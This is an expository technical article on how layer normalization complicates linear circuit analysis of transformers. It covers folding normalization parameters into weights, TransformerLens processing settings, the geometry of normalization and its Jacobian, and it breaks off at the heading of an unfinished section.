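# Layer normalization as a nonlinearity in transformer circuit analysis

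## Normalization layers and the linear account of transformers

Layer normalization brings each activation vector in a neural network to a standard size before the next layer uses it. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) proposed it in *Layer Normalization* to make training faster and more stable. Nearly every large language model now uses their version or a simpler one, RMSNorm, and typically has dozens of these layers.

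Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer neural networks by working out, from their weights and activations, which internal calculations produce a given output. Circuit analysis is the part of this work that traces an output to a few components and the connections between them. It relies on the fact that the components of a transformer, the architecture of almost all current language models, pass information to one another mostly through addition and matrix multiplication. These operations are linear, so researchers can split them into parts and study each part separately. They can't split a normalization layer this way, because it divides a vector by a number calculated from that same vector.

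### The parts of a transformer

A GPT-style language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. An embedding matrix $W_E$ first turns each token into a vector. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position, so at any depth that vector equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

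Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) make these additions. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from the current and earlier positions to get a set of weights, called the attention pattern. It then multiplies the vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix and adds their weighted sum to the current position. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function to each entry of the result (these entries are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to get its output. A block consists of one attention layer, with several parallel heads, and one MLP.

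After the last block, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream into scores, or logits, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the logits as a sum too, with one term for each head, each MLP and the original token. Their equation, which leaves out normalization, lets a researcher ask how much any single head pushed the model toward a given word.

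### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

and RMSNorm computes

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Centering subtracts the mean $\mu$ from every entry, and RMSNorm omits this step. The divisor, called the scale, is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the entries in LayerNorm and their root mean square $r$ in RMSNorm. The model learns the gain vector $\gamma$ and the offset vector $\beta$ in training, then applies them unchanged to every input. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. In the PyTorch library, *LayerNorm* sets $\epsilon$ to 0.00001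 by default and starts every gain at 1 and every offset at 0, while *RMSNorm* has a gain but no offset.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. They suspected that LayerNorm worked because of the division and that centering was unnecessary. Their models performed about as well without centering on translation, image classification and other tasks, and ran 7 to 64 percent faster. RMSNorm and LayerNorm have the same formula when the entries of a vector average zero.

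Layer normalization differs from the older batch normalization in where its statistics come from. Batch normalization standardizes each neuron's input with a mean and variance taken over many training examples, and after training it uses stored estimates of both. It is then a fixed affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), which a researcher can merge into the adjacent weights. Ba and colleagues took the statistics from a single example instead, because batch statistics work badly with small batches and with sequences of varying length. Layer normalization therefore does the same calculation in training and in use, so its divisor still varies with the input after training.

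Transformers also apply layer normalization at a different point from the one Ba and colleagues mainly considered. In their formulas, the weights come first, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the resulting inputs to the layer's neurons. A transformer normalizes the residual stream before applying the weights, so the scale depends on the entire residual stream vector, including the parts that the next layer's weights would ignore.

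### Where the layers sit

The original transformer normalized the running sum after each layer added its output: $x \leftarrow \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + \mathrm{layer}(x))$. Later models use pre-norm, $x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{layer}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x))$, with one more normalization after the last block to control the size of the final output (*A Survey of Transformers*, 2021). The reason for the change was its effect on training. Experiments in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed that the original arrangement needs a learning-rate warm-up, which pre-norm models can do without. During warm-up, the learning rate climbs gradually from almost nothing.

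Pre-norm also happens to suit circuit analysis, because each layer receives a normalized copy of the residual stream and the stream itself remains a plain sum.

GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have long used as a standard test model, has 25 normalization layers. Each of its 12 blocks has one before the attention heads, which compute their queries, keys and values from its output, and one before the MLP. The last layer comes before the unembedding.

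### Path expansion

The linear account is easiest to see in the attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2021. A model with no layers computes its logits by applying $W_U W_E$ to the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. Attention heads complicate this only because their attention patterns depend on the input. Elhage and colleagues therefore use a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record every attention pattern, then run it again with the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. On the second run, each head is a linear map, and the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

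Suppose the model has two layers with one head in each, and write $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the two linear maps. Each layer adds its output to what came before, so the whole model, without normalization, is a product that multiplies out into a sum:

$$W_U (I + H_2)(I + H_1) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U H_1 W_E + W_U H_2 W_E + W_U H_2 H_1 W_E.$$

This is called path expansion, and each term on the right is a path from input to output. The direct path, $W_U W_E$, skips both heads, while $W_U H_1 W_E$ and $W_U H_2 W_E$ pass through one head each. In $W_U H_2 H_1 W_E$, the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved, and Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. Their models typically had 12 heads per layer, which in a two-layer model gives one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 virtual heads. To test whether the virtual heads mattered, they ran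 the model repeatedly with the attention patterns fixed, each time allowing paths through one more head, and compared the losses. The virtual heads made little difference in that model, so they could concentrate on the other 25 terms.

The same multiplication works between any two layers. Multiplying the matrix one layer uses to write to the residual stream by the matrix a later layer uses to read from it gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. A product near zero means that the later layer takes in almost none of the earlier one's output. MLPs interrupt the expansion because their activation functions are nonlinear. But with attention patterns fixed, the input to each neuron in a one-layer model is still a linear function of the tokens, and the effect of a last-layer neuron on the logits is linear in its activation.

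All of this supposes that a layer's response to a sum is the sum of its responses. For a normalization layer $f$ and two vectors $a$ and $b$ in the residual stream, ignoring gain and offset,

$$f(a+b) = \frac{a+b}{\mathrm{scale}(a+b)} \neq f(a) + f(b),$$

because the share that $a$ receives depends on $b$. (Centering would add nothing to the problem, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.) Take RMSNorm on vectors with two entries, with $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$. The scale of the sum is about 3.54, and $a$ contributes 0.85 to the first entry of the output. Change $b$ to $(0, 40)$ and the contribution of $a$ falls to 0.11, although $a$ is the same as before and $b$ has nothing in the first entry. Now suppose that the next head's weights use only the first entry. The virtual weights between that head and whichever component wrote $b$ are exactly zero, and yet $b$ has cut the head's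 input to about an eighth.

### How the 2021 framework handled it

Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their main text. They called removing MLPs a very dramatic simplification but considered omitting layer normalization and biases superficial. They reasoned that layer normalization adds a good deal of complexity, that it merges into adjacent weights up to a variable scaling, and that batch normalization, which merges completely, could probably replace it. However, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that batch normalization does worse in language models because the data distribution shifts between training and use. They also list Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper among those whose models had no normalization. This seems to be a mistake, since the paper's appendix describes layer normalization at every point where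 a layer takes input from the residual stream.

That appendix contains the argument that most later work relies on. Centering is linear because it only removes one direction from the vector space, and the gain and offset are fixed after training. Elhage and colleagues therefore absorb all three into neighboring weight matrices, a step known as folding, which leaves only the division. They describe it as normalizing "by variance", but the divisor is the standard deviation. Dividing by a number commutes with every matrix multiplication along a path, so the model's output can still be written as a sum over paths, with normalization acting as what they call a variable reweighting of the terms.

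In the two-layer model above, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the scales before the two heads and $s_f$ the scale before the unembedding, ignoring that each token position has its own scales. The direct path then carries the factor $1/s_f$, the path through the first head $1/(s_1 s_f)$, the path through the second $1/(s_2 s_f)$, and the virtual head $1/(s_1 s_2 s_f)$. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that paths through different sets of layers are hard to compare, and give virtual heads built from different layers as an example. They do not dwell on a further difficulty, which is that the factors depend on the paths themselves. Since $s_2$ depends on what the first head wrote, and $s_f$ on what both heads wrote, removing one path changes the coefficients of others.

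The normalization layer before the first attention layer avoids the problem. In the models of the 2021 paper, information about a token's position enters only the queries and keys, so the vector arriving there is the embedding of a single token, and its scale depends only on that token. Elhage and colleagues could therefore normalize each embedding vector once, store the result and remove the normalization layer, as they did for their one-layer models. This does not work for later layers, because the vectors they receive depend on the surrounding text.

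### Three complaints

By 2024, frustration with layer normalization was common in circuit analysis. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) opens with this frustration and groups most of the reasons for it into three complaints.

The most practical problem concerns the final normalization layer. Without it, adding a given vector to the residual stream would always change the logits by the same amount, and a researcher could multiply any component's output by the unembedding to get its contribution, a method called direct logit attribution. With it, the effect of the same vector depends on what else the residual stream holds. Normalization also causes problems for attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of what would happen if one swapped an activation between two prompts. Heimersheim quotes Chris Olah and colleagues, who in 2023 called this "reason #78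 for why interpretability researchers hate LayerNorm". At a single token position, the final normalization divides every component's contribution by the same number, so their relative sizes can still be compared. Problems arise when a researcher compares contributions across positions or asks what the model would have predicted without a component.

Heimersheim also complains that a transformer does not decompose well into separate paths unless the researcher approximates the normalization layers. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to the scale that each normalization layer divides by, because each component affects almost every later component through it. In GPT-2 small, the output of the first block's heads enters 24 of the 25 normalization layers. A full account of the influence of one of these heads would therefore have to include its effect on 24 scales. In practice, researchers hold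 the scales constant, and Heimersheim cites three teams that did so in 2023 and 2024.

Treating LayerNorm's scale as a constant is safe only if the division doesn't affect the model's computation in an important way, and nobody knew whether it did. LayerNorm was introduced to help training, so the division might be unnecessary afterwards, but a trained model can exploit any nonlinearity it contains. Heimersheim cites Winsor (2022), who showed that LayerNorm can serve as the only nonlinearity in toy models, and Stolfo et al. (2024), who suggested that language models use it to regulate their confidence. To test whether the division matters, he fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it worked with every scale replaced by a constant.

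## Folding the learned parameters into neighboring matrices

Researchers can remove every part of a normalization layer except the division without retraining the model or changing its outputs. In a pre-norm transformer, a matrix multiplication always comes straight after a normalization layer. Centering, gain and offset are affine operations, so they combine with that multiplication into a single multiplication by a new matrix plus a new bias. Folding computes the new matrices and biases once and stores them in place of the old ones.

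### Gain and offset

Let $x$ be the vector that arrives from the residual stream and $y = (x - \mu\mathbf{1})/\sigma$ the same vector after centering and division, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector whose entries are all 1. The normalization layer outputs $\gamma \odot y + \beta$. If the next layer multiplies this by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$, the result is

$$W(\gamma \odot y + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,y + \big(b + W\beta\big).$$

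Here $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ is the diagonal matrix of the gains. Multiplying $W$ by it on the right scales each column of $W$ by the matching gain. The folded matrix is $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ and the folded bias is $b + W\beta$. Neither depends on the input, so the replacement holds for any text.

For example, a neuron that reads a stream with two entries might have weights $W = (2, -1)$ and no bias, and the normalization layer before it might have gain $(0.5, 3)$ and offset $(1, 0)$. If the stream holds $x = (3, 1)$, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalized vector is $y = (1, -1)$. Gain and offset turn this into $(1.5, -3)$, and the neuron's input is $2 \times 1.5 + (-1) \times (-3) = 6$. The folded row is $(2 \times 0.5, -1 \times 3) = (1, -3)$ and the folded bias is $2 \times 1 + (-1) \times 0 = 2$. Applied directly to $y$, they also give $1 + 3 + 2 = 6$.

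The bias has to be computed from the original weights. Folding the gain first and then multiplying the offset by the new row incorrectly gives a bias of 1 and a neuron input of 5.

### Centering

Subtracting the mean is a multiplication by a fixed matrix:

$$x - \mu\mathbf{1} = \Big(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Big)x = Px.$$

$P$ is a projection that removes the part of $x$ along $\mathbf{1}$ and leaves the part perpendicular to it unchanged. Since $y$ already has mean zero, $Py = y$, so the folded matrix $W' = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ can be replaced with $W'P$ without changing the output. Multiplying by $P$ on the right subtracts each row's mean from every entry in that row. In the example, the row $(1, -3)$ has mean $-1$ and becomes $(2, -2)$, and the output is still $2 + 2 + 2 = 6$.

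Centering has to come after folding in the gain. Centering the raw row $(2, -1)$ first gives $(1.5, -1.5)$, and multiplying by the gain then produces $(0.75, -4.5)$. Applied to $y$, that row gives 5.25 before the bias is added, but the correct value is 4.

Once every row of the matrix sums to zero, centering the input vector doesn't change the product. For example, the row $(2, -2)$ gives 4 for both the uncentered vector $(3, 1)$ and its centered version $(1, -1)$. Computing the scale $\sigma$ still requires the mean, because $\sigma$ is a standard deviation.

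Researchers can also fold centering into the weights that write to the residual stream. Adding the same number to every entry of $x$ changes neither $y$ nor $\sigma$, so if LayerNorm stands before every matrix that reads the stream, the stream's mean never affects anything. A researcher can therefore subtract the mean from every vector that the model writes there: each token and position embedding, each column of the output matrices of the heads and MLPs, and the output biases. The stream's entries then average zero at every depth. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 entries, so the model can use only 767 dimensions. The notes on this step in *further comments*, a documentation page for the TransformerLens library, give no reason why losing a dimension would help a model, and their author doubts that it does.

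### RMSNorm

RMSNorm has no offset and doesn't subtract the mean, so folding it only multiplies $W$ by $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$. Neither way of absorbing centering is valid here. Apart from $\epsilon$, the squared scale $r^2$ equals $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$, so the stream's mean contributes to the divisor. For $x = (3, 1)$, the scale is about 2.24 and the output before the gain is $(1.34, 0.45)$. Removing the mean from the writing matrices would change both the input and the output to $(1, -1)$. Centering the rows of $W$ would also fail, since RMSNorm's output generally has a nonzero mean that affects its product with $W$.

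Centering the writing matrices of a LayerNorm model gives its residual stream a mean of zero, so the standard deviation $\sigma$ equals the root mean square $r$. After folding, the model is in effect an RMSNorm model with every gain equal to 1. Heimersheim writes that after folding both normalizations are equivalent and amount to division by the standard deviation. This is true of LayerNorm models but not generally of models trained with RMSNorm, because nothing forces their residual stream to have mean zero.

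Engineers use the same identity to make models faster. *FlashNorm* (2024) builds on the fact that a linear layer often follows RMSNorm, so the gains can be folded into that layer's weights.

### One normalization layer, several matrices

The normalization layer before attention feeds the queries, keys and values, so folding it puts a copy of its gain into each of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and adds $W_Q\beta$, $W_K\beta$ and $W_V\beta$ to the corresponding biases. The layer can drop its own gain only when every matrix has a copy. In GPT-2 small, the gains of 25 normalization layers end up in 49 matrices, four in each of the 12 blocks plus the unembedding, counting the query, key and value matrices once per block. Some newer MLPs have a gate, a second matrix that reads the same vector and also needs the gain.

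Once folded in, the attention offset has a different effect in the keys, queries and values. A head computes its attention pattern by applying a softmax to the dot products of the current query with each key. In a model like GPT-2, where the keys go into the dot product unmodified, the offset in the keys adds the same amount to every score for a given query, so it doesn't change the softmax output. The offset in the queries gives each key position a bonus or penalty that is the same for every query that can attend to it. The offset in the values contributes one fixed vector, because a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. The head adds this vector to the stream at every position, regardless of the input.

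### Centering the unembedding

Researchers usually apply one more centering step at the same time, which works because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Softmax turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so adding $c$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^c$, which cancels. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, logits of 7 and 5 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 1 and $-1$.

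A researcher can subtract from the unembedding matrix its mean over the vocabulary, separately for each entry of the residual stream, so that a component that raises every logit equally doesn't appear to favor the token under study. This shifts all the logits at a given position by the same constant, which preserves the probabilities and the differences between logits. The centering in the fold instead subtracts a mean over the residual stream's entries, separately for each token, and leaves the logits unchanged.

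The step is invalid when the model applies a nonlinear function between the logits and the softmax. Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, applies a soft cap that uses tanh to squeeze each logit into a fixed range. Adding the same constant to every logit before the cap therefore doesn't shift them all equally after it.

### The procedure in TransformerLens

TransformerLens, an open-source library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, loads language models into a common format so that researchers can read and edit the models' activations. When it loads a model that uses LayerNorm, it makes four changes by default, each controlled by its own setting.

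| Setting | Change to the weights | Logits | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | Folds gain and offset into the next matrices and centers their rows | Same | Same |
| `center_writing_weights` | Subtracts the mean from every vector written to the stream | Same | Loses its mean at each position |
| `center_unembed` | Subtracts the vocabulary mean from the unembedding | Shift by one constant per position | Same |
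| `fold_value_biases` | Moves the value biases into the attention layer's output bias | Same | Same, though single heads' outputs change by a constant |

TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/*, an annotated listing of the library's source code from early 2025, shows the order of operations. For each block, the code folds the offset into the three attention biases, multiplies the three matrices by the gain, deletes the normalization layer's parameters and then centers the rows. It treats the MLP and the unembedding the same way. For RMSNorm, the code skips the offset and doesn't center the rows or the writing matrices. It also doesn't center the writing matrices in a few older models that use LayerNorm inside the blocks and RMSNorm before the unembedding, because centering them is invalid if even one normalization layer responds to the mean.

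After folding, each normalization layer has no learned parameters and only centers and divides its input. In some models, the layers that read this input have no bias to absorb the offset. According to the *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module, TransformerLens currently creates zero biases in such cases, for example in the attention layers of GPT-Neo, and then adds the offset to them.

Folding leaves the model's predictions unchanged algebraically, but an implementation can still contain errors, which are easy to check for. TransformerLens can also load a model with every processing setting off, using `from_pretrained_no_processing`. A researcher loads the model both ways, runs the same texts through both copies and compares the log probabilities at every position. Comparing the logits themselves requires `center_unembed` to be off in both copies. Checking only that both copies predict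 the same token is a weak test, since a small error in a bias will often leave the top choice unchanged. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the researcher can switch the settings on one at a time to find the cause. The library has its own benchmarks for this, which TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing module* describes as testing each operation alone and in combination.

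Folding rounds each entry again when it stores the new product. This is harmless in 32-bit arithmetic but less so in 16-bit. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, a later listing of the main model code, contains a warning that recommends loading reduced-precision models without any processing.

Centering the writing matrices of a LayerNorm model also changes its activations, because it subtracts each residual stream vector's mean from that vector. A direction found in one version of the model, such as the weights of a classifier trained on its activations, may therefore give different readings in the other.

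### Comparing weights after folding

Researchers often study a model's weights without running it, by measuring how large a neuron's weight vector is or how closely one component's output direction matches another's input direction. With raw weights, these measurements are partly arbitrary, because doubling one entry of both the gain and the offset and halving the matching column of $W$ changes the norms of the weight vectors but not the model's outputs. Apart from the bias, the model's behavior depends only on the product of gain and matrix, and folding leaves only that product. In Google's Gemma 3 models, some gains are negative or very large, so the raw weights can be very misleading.

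The raw weights of the neuron from the earlier example are misleading. If a component writes the vector $(1, 2)$ to the stream, its dot product with the raw row $(2, -1)$ is zero, which suggests that the vector adds nothing to the neuron's input. Its dot product with the folded and centered row $(2, -2)$ is $-2$, so at a given scale the component lowers the neuron's input. A component that writes $(1, 1)$ has a dot product of 1 with the raw row and 0 with the folded, centered row. Zero is correct, because LayerNorm removes that vector entirely. Folding and centering also change the row's norm, from 2.24 to 2.83.

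The same holds for direct logit attribution. The TransformerLens function that returns the residual stream direction for a token carries a warning that its results will mislead, and may be wrong, if the user hasn't folded the final normalization layer. A related mistake is to calculate a neuron's input by multiplying the residual stream by the MLP's input matrix without normalizing the stream first. *Further comments* calls this a passable approximation but says that folding does much better.

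In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain that the practice generally serves to remove irrelevant components and free choices of parameterization before weights are compared. They fold and center GPT-2, LLaMA 2 and other models before searching for entropy neurons, which are final-layer neurons that change a model's confidence mainly through the final scale. Their search depends on which directions the unembedding maps to almost nothing, and folding changes those directions. If the raw unembedding sends a vector $v$ to zero, the folded one sends $v$ to zero after each entry is divided by its gain. Once the rows of the unembedding have been centered, the folded unembedding also sends $\mathbf{1}$ to exactly zero, whatever the model learned.

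### Where folding is partial or impossible

Folding needs a matrix directly after the normalization layer. An extra normalization layer inside an MLP is no obstacle if it comes before the MLP's output matrix, and TransformerLens folds one of this kind in a set of small research models. Normalization of a layer's output is different. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 apply RMSNorm to the input of each attention layer and MLP and again to its output, just before adding the output to the stream. With $z$ for the raw output, the update is

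$$x \leftarrow x + \gamma \odot \frac{z}{r(z)}.$$

Here an addition follows the gain, so no neighboring matrix can absorb it. A later matrix $W$ would compute $Wx + W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,z/r(z)$, so it would need one set of weights for the stream's old contents $x$ and another for the new term. The gain can't be folded backward into the matrix that produced $z$ either, because the division comes between them. For $z = (1, 1)$ and gain $(0.5, 3)$, the correct output is $(0.5, 3)$. If the earlier matrix already includes the gain, RMSNorm receives $(0.5, 3)$, divides it by its RMS of 2.15 and returns $(0.23, 1.39)$, which has the right direction but the wrong length.

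The gain can still be included in an analysis of paths. For a path from a Gemma head to a later layer, the researcher places $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ between the head's output matrix and the later layer's input matrix, and keeps $1/r(z)$ as an additional varying factor. Weight norms become harder to interpret, because doubling all the weights that produce $z$ doubles $r(z)$ and leaves the output unchanged. The size of an MLP's output matrix therefore does not show how much the MLP writes. Gemma's input normalization layers fold as usual. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes only the outputs within its blocks. TransformerLens switches off folding for it altogether, although the algebra would allow the gain before the unembedding to be folded.

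Query-key normalization, which Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 also use, runs into the same difficulty inside the attention calculation. It divides each query $q$ and each key $k$ by its own scale and applies gains $\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_k$, so the score before the softmax is proportional to

$$\frac{(\gamma_q \odot q)\cdot(\gamma_k \odot k)}{r(q)\,r(k)}.$$

The gain $\gamma_q$ has no neighboring matrix to fold into, because $W_Q$ comes before the division by $r(q)$ and the next operation is a dot product with another vector that depends on the input. Moving $\gamma_q$ back into $W_Q$ would replace $r(q)$ with $r(\gamma_q \odot q)$, which varies differently across queries. If there is a normalization layer before attention, its gain still folds into $W_Q$ and $W_K$. That layer's scale also drops out of the attention pattern when the queries and keys have no biases, because dividing the layer's input by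 a number divides $q$ by the same number, and the second normalization undoes this.

Tied embeddings cause a milder problem. Many models, including GPT-2, use a single matrix to embed tokens and, transposed, to compute logits. Folding the final gain changes the unembedding to $W_E^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$, while the embedding has to stay $W_E$. Code that keeps one copy would rescale every token's embedding along with the unembedding. Rescaling the whole stream to $\gamma \odot x$ wouldn't solve this, because layer normalization would then divide by the standard deviation of $\gamma \odot x$, which isn't a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of $x$. The researcher has to untie the two matrices to make the fold exact. For GPT-2 small, this means storing about 39 million more numbers, one for each pair of its 50,257 tokens and 768 stream entries.

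Folding also fails if a model adds something between the normalization layer and the matrix. In the Shortformer variant, which *further comments* describes, the model adds a position vector $p$ to the input of the query and key matrices. The gain $\gamma$ doesn't apply to $p$ in $W_Q(\gamma \odot y + \beta + p)$, but a folded $W_Q$ would multiply $p$ by it. TransformerLens doesn't fold these models. It also doesn't fold mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many parallel MLPs, although the algebra would allow it. The experts and the router that chooses among them take the same normalized vector as input, so folding could copy the gain into all of them.

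In an ordinary pre-norm model with none of these features, only the varying factor $1/\sigma$ or $1/r$ cannot be folded into the weights. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, trained models while gradually replacing this factor in every block with a constant $c$. The constant can be folded into the weights along with the gain, giving $c\,W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ and leaving no separate normalization layer. In their text generation test, the models ran up to 1.14 times as fast as the originals when the constant was a separate multiplication, and up to 1.18 times as fast when it was folded into the weights.

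## What dividing by the scale does to a vector

After folding, a normalization layer only divides by the scale, apart from the centering that LayerNorm needs to compute that scale. The division gives every vector the same length and keeps its direction. As a result, the next layer responds less to a given change in the residual stream when the stream vector is long. The contents of one part of the stream also affect the size of everything the next layer reads from the other parts.

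### Hyperplane and sphere

The centering matrix $P$ projects a vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$, a flat space with one dimension fewer than the full space. Write $|x|$ for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If one ignores $\epsilon$, the standard deviation of the entries of $x$ is $|Px|/\sqrt{d}$ and their root mean square is $|x|/\sqrt{d}$. With gain and offset folded away, this gives

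$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{Px}{|Px|}, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{|x|}.$$

Every output has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 27.7 in GPT-2 small. LayerNorm's outputs lie on a sphere inside the hyperplane, and RMSNorm's lie on a sphere in the full space. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) also describes LayerNorm as removing the component along $\mathbf{1}$, scaling the rest to length one and multiplying by $\sqrt{d}$.

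The vector $(1, 2, 3)$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.82, so LayerNorm turns it into $(-1.22, 0, 1.22)$. It gives the same output for $(10, 20, 30)$ and for $(101, 102, 103)$. RMSNorm also gives the same output for $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(10, 20, 30)$, which is $(0.46, 0.93, 1.39)$. But it turns $(101, 102, 103)$ into $(0.99, 1.00, 1.01)$, because that vector points almost exactly along the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$.

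Gupta and colleagues call LayerNorm irreversible. The right fixed gain and offset can undo batch normalization, but no fixed pair can undo LayerNorm, because its mean and standard deviation differ for every vector. The loss affects only the copy that the next layer receives, since the residual stream keeps its length. That length can still influence a layer indirectly, because normalization shrinks a component of constant size more when the whole vector is longer. A model can use this effect in its computations.

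Centering also ties LayerNorm to the coordinates in which the model stores its vectors. If one rotates the whole space, RMSNorm with a gain of 1 simply returns the rotated version of its old output, because rotation changes no lengths. LayerNorm does not, because the all-ones direction stays where it was. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, calls LayerNorm the one notable basis-dependent operation in a standard transformer's forward pass. (The MLP's activation functions act on the neurons' own coordinates and not on the stream's.)

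The constant $\epsilon$ enlarges the scale, so the output falls short of the sphere, although its direction stays the same. With PyTorch's default of 0.00001, LayerNorm's output is 0.0005 percent too short when the entries have a standard deviation of 1, 0.05 percent too short at 0.1, and about 31 percent too short at 0.003. The scale depends on the spread of the entries, not the length of the vector. For example, LayerNorm turns $(5, 5, 5)$ into the zero vector because its entries have no spread.

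### How much the projection removes

LayerNorm differs from RMSNorm only in subtracting the mean first, and the size of the difference depends on the angle $\theta$ between $x$ and $\mathbf{1}$. The mean of the entries is $r\cos\theta$, where $r$ is their root mean square, so their standard deviation is $\sigma = r\sin\theta$. LayerNorm divides by $\sigma$ and RMSNorm divides by $r$. These scales are equal at 90 degrees, but $\sigma$ is 0.4 percent smaller than $r$ at 85 degrees and 13 percent smaller at 60 degrees.

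Gupta and colleagues measured this angle on one million tokens of Wikipedia text in seven models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Five use LayerNorm (GPT-2 XL, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and two Pythia models) and two use RMSNorm (Llama 2 and Llama 3). In every model except GPT-2 XL, the stream vectors were at about 90 degrees to $\mathbf{1}$ on average before normalization, with a very small spread.

They also trained pairs of GPT-2-style models in four sizes, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair were identical except that one used LayerNorm and the other RMSNorm. In the largest pair, the average angle to $\mathbf{1}$ was about 90 degrees at every checkpoint in both models. The angles to two arbitrarily chosen vectors were also about 90 degrees on average, so $\mathbf{1}$ behaved like any other direction.

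Gupta and colleagues conclude from these angles that centering is redundant, and they recommend RMSNorm, which takes less compute. Their conclusion fits Zhang and Sennrich's finding that models perform about as well without centering, but the angles are indirect evidence for it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. An average near 90 degrees is also compatible with a few tokens having a large mean, and Gupta and colleagues did not switch off centering in a trained LayerNorm model to see whether its predictions changed. The exception, GPT-2 XL, also matters because it belongs to the family of models that circuit analysis has used most.

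### The derivative of a normalization layer

The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its partial derivatives. Multiplying it by a small change in the input gives approximately the resulting change in the output. The Jacobian of a normalization layer can be worked out by hand.

Take a centered vector $x$, so that $Px = x$, and add a small vector $v$. Centering turns $v$ into $Pv$. The squared scale, $|x|^2/d$, grows by about $2\,x\cdot v/d$, so the scale itself grows by the fraction $x\cdot v/|x|^2$, and the existing output $x/\sigma$ shrinks by the same fraction. Together, the two changes are

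$$\frac{Pv}{\sigma} - \frac{x}{\sigma}\,\frac{x\cdot v}{|x|^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(P - \frac{xx^{\top}}{|x|^2}\right).$$

For an input that isn't centered, $Px$ takes the place of $x$. For RMSNorm, the identity matrix replaces $P$ and $r$ replaces $\sigma$.

The matrix in parentheses is a projection that removes the parts of $v$ along $\mathbf{1}$ and $x$ and keeps everything else. The residual stream in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so a small change in any of the 766 directions perpendicular to both vectors reaches the next layer multiplied by $1/\sigma$, and a small change in the other two directions has no effect.

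The derivative along $x$ is zero because normalization discards length, so making a vector 1 percent longer doesn't change the output. The $1/\sigma$ in front means that the same change affects the output less when the vector is longer. For example, adding $(0.1, -0.2, 0.1)$ to $(1, 2, 3)$ moves the middle entry of LayerNorm's output from 0 to $-0.24$, while adding it to $(10, 20, 30)$ moves that entry only to $-0.024$.

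The term with $xx^{\top}$ in the Jacobian comes entirely from the scale's response, so holding the scale fixed leaves a derivative of $P/\sigma$. For small changes, the frozen-scale and live-scale calculations therefore differ by exactly the part of the change that points along $x$. A small component that points mostly along the stream appears to matter when the scale is frozen, but it has almost no effect on the normalized vector when the scale is live. This does not hold for larger changes, which is one reason gradient-based methods such as attribution patching make errors.

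### Sensitivity in a whole block

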